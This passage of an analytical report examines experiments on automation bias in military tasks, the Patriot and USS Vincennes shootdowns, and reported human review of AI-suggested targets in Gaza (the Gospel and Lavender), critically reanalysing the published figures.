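People tend to reject good advice when they overrate their own evidence or have seen the system fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often avoid an algorithm after watching it make a mistake. A failure generally changes people's reliance more than a run of successes does, but only if they find out about it. The students could see from their gauges that the aid was wrong, and a doctor may learn of an error from a later test, but an analyst who picks targets may never learn that one was wrong.

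An analyst who has studied one village for months might overrate his own impressions, and would therefore be more at risk of dismissing a correct warning that a family is living in a house. An analyst who receives forty unfamiliar names in a shift has no such impressions, and would be more at risk of accepting whatever the software has attached to those names.

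## What have experiments with military tasks and personnel found?

Experiments with military tasks have found both excessive trust in machines and indifference to them. Participants accepted bad advice most readily when they could check it only against a fading memory. Cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point could see the target, and they followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. The comparison does not show that the cadets' training caused the difference.

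### Friend or enemy aircraft

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features obscured.

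In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in training. In fact, the researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so every adviser had a 50 percent chance of being right.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. The advice was random, so it contradicted the first answer in about half of all rounds. If people seldom changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed a little under half of those it contradicted. They did not consistently defer more to algorithms than to humans. They changed their answers more often for a human when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for an algorithm when it was described as still in training.

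Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience on a scale from 0 to 1. If *x* is that score, their model for AI advice is

log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

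where the constant also absorbs things like age and country. The estimated chance of changing an answer starts at 20 per cent, peaks at 25 and falls to 16 for the highest score.

The rise has better support than the fall. With these coefficients the peak is at a score of 0.42, and three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31. For most of the sample, then, knowing more about AI went with relying on it more. The 16 per cent appears to belong to a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score anyone did achieve, the formula gives about 19 per cent, barely different from people who knew nothing. (A plot of the raw averages puts the peak earlier, at around 0.2.)

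The curve also counts every change of answer, so a switch from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as the reverse. Horowitz and Kahn have more direct evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

### West Point cadets and the public

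In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The average age in both groups was about 22.

To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. They counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer the AI had recommended. They also counted how often participants did not switch when the AI was right, and called this algorithm aversion.

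| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the trials counted, and the AI was right in about half of those. The adjusted rates in the last row cover only trials with wrong advice and control for age, sex, practice score, and background and beliefs about AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets' figure is based on only about 20 mistakes.

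Even the adjusted rates include trials in which the participant had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI, so neither rate measures how often participants who were initially right switched to the AI's wrong answer.

The aversion figures are harder to interpret. The paper says they include only trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. Five easy rounds per participant, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, would give about 1,560 trials for the public and 524 for the cadets, close to the totals in the table. The researchers therefore seem to have counted every easy trial with AI advice. If so, a cadet who said "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it was counted as having rejected correct advice.

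If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were during practice, they would already have agreed with the AI in about 199 of the roughly 258 trials where its advice was right. In the remaining 59 or so, the advice would have corrected them, and they refused it about 30 times and accepted it about 29 times. The public got 52 per cent right during practice, and the same calculation gives them about 304 refusals and 78 acceptances. On this estimate, the cadets refused half of the AI's valid corrections and the public refused four-fifths.

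This estimate is rough because the timed rounds were different from practice. But it means the matching figures of about 45 per cent are not good evidence that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms. Nor do the figures show that aversion was several times as common as automation bias, as the researchers concluded it was.

### Did training protect the cadets?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to training. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making probably helped, but say they cannot prove it, because they had no group of cadets without the training and the two groups differed in many other ways.

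The most important difference is skill at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, the public scored 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's, so accepting the AI's answer may be sensible, given what they have been told.

Skill alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose people recognise some aircraft and guess the rest, so that

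practice accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

where *k* is the share they recognise. The practice scores imply that the public recognised 4 per cent of the aircraft and the cadets 54 per cent. Suppose also that nobody in either group gives up an answer they are sure of, and that everybody gives up three guesses in eight when the AI contradicts them. Wrong advice contradicts a guess only when the guess happens to be right, which is half the time. The public would then follow wrong advice in 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.375, or 18 per cent, of the trials that contained it. The cadets would follow it in 0.46 × 0.5 × 0.375, or about 9 per cent. Those are almost exactly the adjusted rates, although this calculation assumes that both groups have the same attitude to AI.

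The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But five practice questions are a poor test of skill, since a person who guesses every time has an even chance of getting at least three right. The adjustment therefore probably accounted for only part of the difference in skill. Under the guessing model, though, the public should have accepted right advice in 18 per cent of the trials that contained it, and judging by the counts, they did so in about 10 per cent. Differences in skill could plausibly explain much of the gap, but they probably don't explain everything in the data.

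Motivation may have differed too. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45 per cent completed the survey, for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks. These volunteers may have been more conscientious than their classmates, and they had a professional reason to care about identifying aircraft. They also took the survey three years after the public did, by which time many people had begun to use chatbots. The researchers argue that the aircraft task does not depend on such experience. Recognising a wing does not, but experience with chatbots may affect whether people believe an AI.

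Other results in the paper also count against the idea that education about AI explains the cadets' results. The cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background, but in the adjusted analysis this score did not predict who followed wrong advice. Their average score of 0.41 is almost exactly where reliance peaks under the earlier survey's formula, though the researchers had changed the index slightly. The cadets were also more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than people. But they switched their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst (6.5 and 6.1 per cent), so distrust of machines in particular doesn't explain their results either.

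The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this difference as a sign of good calibration. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so a single sentence of description nearly doubled the influence of worthless advice. Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but a military buyer who believes a supplier's untested claims would make the same mistake as the cadets.

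The study is good evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice on this task better than the civilians did, but weak evidence that a course on AI would have the same effect on other soldiers. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### When the evidence has gone

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which participants had to rely on memory. They saw eight grey images of places, each for 650 milliseconds and each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistake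 could kill children.

In two experiments, people identified targets with advice from a robot that told them it could make mistakes. Its advice was random. In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in the trials where it disagreed fell from 72 per cent to 54 per cent. In the second, 423 people did the task online. They reversed their identification 67 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those trials fell from 65 per cent to 41 per cent. The robot disagreed in half the trials, and people almost never changed their minds when it agreed, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

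Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. People reversed their decisions in 68 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid and 65 per cent of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. This added confidence doesn't help an analyst who has identified a target correctly, and it makes an analyst who has made a mistake less likely to look again.

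Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The term fits in that the robot deserved no trust, but the participants had almost no way to find that out. When two advisers disagree on a question with two possible answers, it makes sense to side with the one who is right more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so most of them were acting reasonably given their false belief that the robot was better at it.

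They received no feedback that could have corrected it, and the number of disagreements would not have shown them that the robot's answers were random. If a robot was right 90 per cent of the time and a person 65 per cent, they would disagree in 38 per cent of trials, or between four and five times in twelve. The random robot disagreed about six times, a difference few people would notice.

Holbrook and colleagues did not include a group advised by a human, so some of the effect may be an ordinary willingness to take a second opinion. They also say that their task does not resemble real targeting procedures. It is mildly reassuring for civilians that people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

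Earlier studies examined how people respond when they learn about an aid's mistakes. In 2003 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) simulated a rifle-mounted device that identified friendly soldiers and otherwise reported "unknown". Participants used the "unknown" signal more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was.

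The form of the advice also matters. In a 2007 simulation by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 18 people matched weapons to targets with different kinds of automated help. When a generally reliable aid made an error, accuracy fell more if the aid had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. This is consistent with civilian findings that wrong advice does more harm when people have little reason or opportunity to check the raw evidence.

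### The cadets who ignored the labels

An Australian experiment simulated a soldier's decision to fire more closely and found no reliance on AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely operated weapon, and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared carrying either a gun or something harmless. The trainees had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

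Some clips had boxes and labels like those that object-recognition software produces. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets made the right decision.

Correct labels failed to improve the cadets' decisions even in a set of clips where they badly needed help, which makes it harder to see this as healthy independence. In these clips, a man came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, as their format suggests, the cadets made the right decision in the clearer footage about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle but only 29 per cent when he had a camera. That means they shot the man with the camera about seven times in ten, and closer to nine in ten in the blurrier footage.

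Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own judgment over the labels, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. The warning may have kept them from being misled by wrong labels, but also from using correct ones.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the clearer camera-and-rifle footage, the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have raised the odds of a right decision by about half, compared with the average clip. The published model also does not test whether labels helped more with the camera than with the rifle, which is where one would expect to see a benefit. One can fairly conclude that the labels did not dominate the cadets' judgment, but they may still have influenced it.

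### What soldiers say about AI and what they do

Surveys suggest that American officers and cadets are cautious about AI. Paul Lushenko, who has studied both groups, ran a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which respondents judged hypothetical systems that differed in several features at once. Kahn and colleagues summarise his findings, some from work with Robert Sparrow, by saying that military respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. These findings show which systems respondents say they would accept, but not whether they would notice a wrong label when they are busy.

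People's written comments about a machine can be a poor guide to how much it influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a simulated command post. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians would die. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean 6 million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians would mean 4 million.

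When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. Several cadets in the robot group wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but cadets in that group changed their choice about as often as those with a human adviser. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. About a third of all the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start.

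Tossell and colleagues tested moral trade-offs rather than target identification, so there was no correct answer against which to judge the advice. They also had no group that answered the question three times without advice, and some people change their minds just because they are asked again. Still, the robot and the human had similar effects, which matches the West Point result. In both experiments, cadets seem to have responded to the advice itself, with little regard for whether it came from a machine.

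### Conditions that these experiments left out

The participants in these experiments were civilians, students and cadets who each made the decision alone, not serving targeting teams. Analysts with years of practice would probably spot more of a machine's errors in imagery they know well, but they might also trust it more if they had seen it be right thousands of times. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants and with mid-career and late-career officers, and team experiments on what happens when an organisation's official procedures are to trust the software.

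The advice was also far less reliable than an armed force would knowingly accept. In the aircraft and robot experiments, it was right half the time. Researchers need plenty of wrong advice to get results from ten or twelve trials, but people cannot become complacent about a system in so few trials, especially one that keeps contradicting them. If the reliability paradox applies to targeting, it would appear after months of using software that is nearly always right, when a wrong nomination comes up once a shift or once a week.

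No one worked at the pace of a real campaign either. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Its time limits applied to one aircraft at a time, and the cadets had no radio to answer and no commander waiting for the next target. Tiredness and competing tasks would probably make people check less. As with the shooter task, real consequences could make people more careful or less careful, and we can't tell which from a bonus of 0.1 per cent of a course mark.

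The experiments with modern AI also tested only how people respond to advice they receive. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect omission errors, because participants could correct an answer only after the adviser had made a recommendation. None of the other teams measured omission errors either.

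## What do the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns show?

Three mistaken shootdowns show what crews with highly automated air defences did under a real threat, which the experiments could not reproduce. In 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had classified as missiles. The Patriot crew whose decision we know most about acted on the computer's wrong classification and had little means of discovering the error in time. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the climb, and the crew could have discovered their mistake by reading a number on a console.

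### The Patriot shootdowns

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, while a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. An identification friend-or-foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code, got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

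The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The lack of an IFF reply was also one of the criteria, so it did not independently confirm the classification, though it seemed to.

The Tornado's transponder did not respond because of a fault, most likely a failed power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The coalition's aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace, which the crew could not see, would probably have helped them recognise a friendly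 aircraft with a failed transponder.

The crew were fully trained, but the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In early April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Much less is public about this shootdown. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated both shootdowns, but its full report is classified and its public summary gives no timeline. According to the summary, Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The F/A-18 must have been the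 one classified as a ballistic missile, so tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved White. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

The base rate made such mistakes likely. The board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. If just one flight in a hundred had failed to answer an IFF signal, there would have been about 410 silent friendly flights, compared with nine missiles. The board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Its summary mentions no Iraqi anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired none, every alarm for one was false, even if the computer rarely raised them.

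### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The record of the Vincennes shootdown is much fuller, because Aegis stored what its sensors detected and which buttons many of the operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Defense published its report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

The crew had reasons to expect an attack on 3 July. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian operation over the American holiday weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai.

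| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft over Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away, sending Mode III code 6760 | Labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles; still only Mode III | Reported a military code and tagged the aircraft as an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; headquarters agreed but told them to warn it first |
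| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | Held fire on the captain's decision and kept sending warnings |
| 06:53 | 12,000 feet at 14 miles | Began reporting to the captain that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet at 8 miles | The first missile hit |

The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks. When an officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

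The aircraft's failure to answer warnings counted heavily against it. But the investigators thought an airliner's pilot would have been busy with the climb and air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Some warnings also went out on a military frequency and addressed an "Iranian F-14", so an airliner's pilot who heard one would have had little reason to think it was meant for him. A civilian pilot was therefore nearly as likely as an attacker to stay silent, just as a civilian driver may misunderstand a soldier's signal.

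### A stray code and a false descent

The F-14 label came from an IFF code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but the crew's intelligence linked Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor saw that code on a separate display, which showed IFF replies from a distance he set manually and did not follow an aircraft as it moved. He selected Flight 655 at take-off and left the setting at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The investigators thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried signals unusually far. Aegis itself never matched a Mode II code to the airliner.

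The investigators could not fully explain the reports of a descent. The main source of these reports was the tactical information coordinator, who announced falling altitudes over an internal voice channel at every opportunity and was shouting by the end. His console should have shown the altitude rising. He may have misread it, or he may have called out only distances, which were falling, and listeners may have mistaken them for altitudes. The large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude.

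A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist offered a further explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is certain of what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit. On this account, the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, expected it to descend, and so reported a descent. This would be confirmation bias strong enough to make him misread a number. The explanation is plausible, but the two specialists arrived after the hearings had ended, and the coordinator would have made the same reports if he had simply confused distance with altitude.

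Nobody corrected him, although the officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude on his own console. That officer passed the reports on as fact, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Three other crew members also remembered a descent, though perhaps not independently. One remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which was the altitude of the falling wreck 33 seconds after the missile hit. He seems to have remembered evidence that would have justified the decision, like the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never shown.

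A reused track number may also have caused confusion. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted another ship's number for it, 4131. A British warship soon used 4474 for a friendly aircraft far to the south-east. An operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and saw data for an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two of his colleagues later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, when its speed was about 380. The investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships, and the similarity in speeds may be a coincidence.

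Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the F-14 label made no difference, because the aircraft would otherwise have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also thought the reports of a descent were unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last of those reports "may have been pivotal". Crist's view fits the timeline better. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, when the aircraft was already labelled an F-14, and fired only after it had come closer and his crew had told him it was diving.

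The crew of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft but judged it differently. Two of its sailors recalled identifying it as an Iranian pilgrimage flight, and its captain decided it was no threat. But unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading toward it.

The false account also persisted after the shootdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account with the inquiry's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside the usual air corridor, but the data tapes showed it climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

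### Opposite errors?

Aegis held conflicting information about the aircraft the Vincennes shot down, so the case is hard to describe as simply too little trust in a machine, the reverse of the Patriot cases. The recorded altitude, speed and code all fitted an airliner, but a sailor had entered the label "unknown assumed enemy". Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Crowe pointed out, and its radar did not show operators an aircraft's size. Yet Kahn and colleagues, in their comparison of the two systems, write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, and describe the Vincennes as a case in which a bias against automation caused harm.

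There is also no sign that anyone read the correct altitude and decided the computer was wrong. The people who repeated the false figures apparently believed they were reporting what the machine showed, so this was not algorithm aversion. The adviser's mistake looks more like complacency, except that he failed to check his shipmates' reports rather than a machine's output.

The Vincennes case therefore supports the claim that correct data do not protect civilians if the people deciding rely on someone else's reading of the data. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. That does not show that Aegis should have made the decision, because it could not recognise an airliner, and a rule based on the label alone would have treated Flight 655 as an enemy from the first minute.

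The Tornado case shows that the person deciding whether to fire may add little protection when all his information comes from the same wrong classification. It does not show how often Patriot crews believed false alarms, because there is no public record of how many times a crew saw a false missile symbol and held fire.

### Was automation bias to blame for the Patriot cases?

Many writers think automation bias contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues argue that Army doctrine, repetitive drills and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had biased operators towards the system. They quote one researcher who found in the operators "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", and another who concluded that with badly trained staff, a semi-automatic system is "de facto a fully automated system". SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board had concluded that Patriot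 had too much autonomy.

The case for automation bias in the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is weak, however, because the British inquiry describes very little contrary evidence that they could have used. They had no data link to headquarters and no code for the simpler form of IFF, and what they took for a missile was a minute away. They could have radioed the neighbouring battery or waited. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but the crew could not have known that, and a real missile might have killed them.

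Design, doctrine and equipment explain more of this shootdown than the crew's state of mind does. If the computer had been given criteria suited to Iraq, or the Tornado's transponder had worked, the computer would probably not have shown a missile, and even a trusting crew would have had no false alarm to act on. A more sceptical crew, with nothing else changed, would still have had to hold fire against their training while a missile appeared to be coming at them. The training did lead the crew to trust the software too much, but Army policy was that operators should trust it.

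The Defense Science Board similarly blamed the IFF system, poor information sharing between air defence systems, and Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software", which suited a heavy missile attack better than skies full of friendly aircraft. It added that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, recounted the history of Patriot's automation in *Patriot Wars* (2017). His publisher, the think tank CNAS (2017), describes the causes of the shootdowns as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

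*Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Patriot and the Vincennes shootdowns to flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software. This explanation fits the overly broad missile criteria and the IFF display that did not follow its target. It is compatible with automation bias, because it explains why the operators had a wrong or confusing display. It fits the false reports of a descent less well, because the console showed the right altitude.

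The public evidence on the F/A-18 shootdown is too limited to choose between these explanations. What the crew saw and whether a person approved the launch are unclear from the summary.

### How the Army and Navy organised human control

Patriot and Aegis offer similar levels of automation. In both, people can identify targets themselves, let the system pick out threats for them to engage, or let it fire unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to show how differently organisations can govern similar machines. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, because crews would have so little time to respond to a ballistic missile. But in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft.

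The Navy leaves more of the identification to people. Several trained sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but it also tells sailors that they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come. A sailor who followed that rule would treat the lack of a correct reply much as Patriot's software did.

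The comparison does not show which approach is safer, because it rests on one ship and two batteries, and Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, while the Vincennes was fighting a surface battle close to an airport. It does show that involving more people can give an error more chances to spread. On the Vincennes, Rogers had taken the job of coordinating the ship's air defence away from the position that normally did it, and left an inexperienced officer in that position. Crist thought this removed a second check on the reports. The data tapes show the inexperienced officer repeatedly pressing buttons in the wrong order while another operator asked more than 20 times for permission to proceed.

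### What changed afterwards

After the Vincennes shootdown, Crist ordered a correction to the standing instruction that labelled every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and redesign the displays so a captain could quickly pick out vital information. The inquiry found no culpable conduct, and the Secretary of Defense had the one administrative censure withdrawn, according to his covering memo in the U.S. Department of Defense file.

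The RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. Either measure might have kept the Tornado from looking like a missile, but they did not address the Patriot crew's actions.

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to IFF, better sharing of information and safe return corridors for aircraft. Operators would need these other improvements to make use of the extra control, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power to hold fire. The board expected missiles and aircraft to attack at the same time in future wars, which would give crews more to check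 without giving them more time.

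## What is known about human review of AI-recommended targets in Gaza?

The Israeli military confirms that its analysts used two data tools, the Gospel and Lavender, to help find targets in Gaza, and says that people examined and approved every target. Anonymous Israeli officers say that early in the war, reviewers of alleged junior militants sometimes checked little more than that the person was a man. Neither side has published records that would settle the dispute. If the officers are right, reviewers in Gaza had evidence they could have checked, unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, but their superiors did not require them to check it.

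### The three systems

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects to attack. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, gives the fullest outside description of it. The Gospel's algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media, and produce coordinates for suspected tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a list called the target bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine generated 100 a day.

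+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, reports that the Lavender system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The system learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for those characteristics in everyone else. A person's score can rise if they are in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or if they frequently change their phone number or address. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

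A tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerts an officer when a marked person appears to have entered his family's home, and the officer then marks the house for bombing. According to +972, strikes sometimes hit a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time whether he was there. This error can kill a family even when Lavender identified the man correctly.

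Israel's military, the IDF (2024), says in an account it last updated in October 2026 that an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike.

### What officers told +972 Magazine

Six intelligence officers told the magazine that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after lengthy cross-checking of evidence about each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the army did not know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

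About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged the selections correct about 90 per cent of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists in full. Officers did not have to ask why the software had selected someone or look at the raw intelligence, and sources said they were in effect to treat its output as an order. Four of the six sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people.

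The claim that a review took 20 seconds comes from B. alone. He said he spent about that long on each target, reviewed dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A later +972 Magazine article attributes the figure to "intelligence officers", which makes the evidence sound broader than it is. B. was describing only the check on a target's identity, and a strike still depended on an estimate of how many civilians it would kill.

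A shortage of staff does not fully explain such short reviews. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. Working eight hours a day on nothing but Lavender's list, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in a little over two weeks. They had other work, so reviews that long may not have been feasible. But an officer who defended the practice told +972 that with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it", which suggests that the army could have checked more and chose not to.

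### What a 10 per cent error rate implies

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 per cent of them, it wrongly marked 3,700 people, or about one in 620 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. In a population that size, a system that wrongly marks less than 0.2 per cent of people can still wrongly mark thousands.

The 10 per cent is a share of the people marked, so it cannot be compared with the "90 per cent accurate" figure for the system in the invented town described earlier, where two-thirds of the people flagged were civilians.

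The figure of 3,700 is uncertain for several reasons. Sampling error is a minor one. With a sample of 300, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

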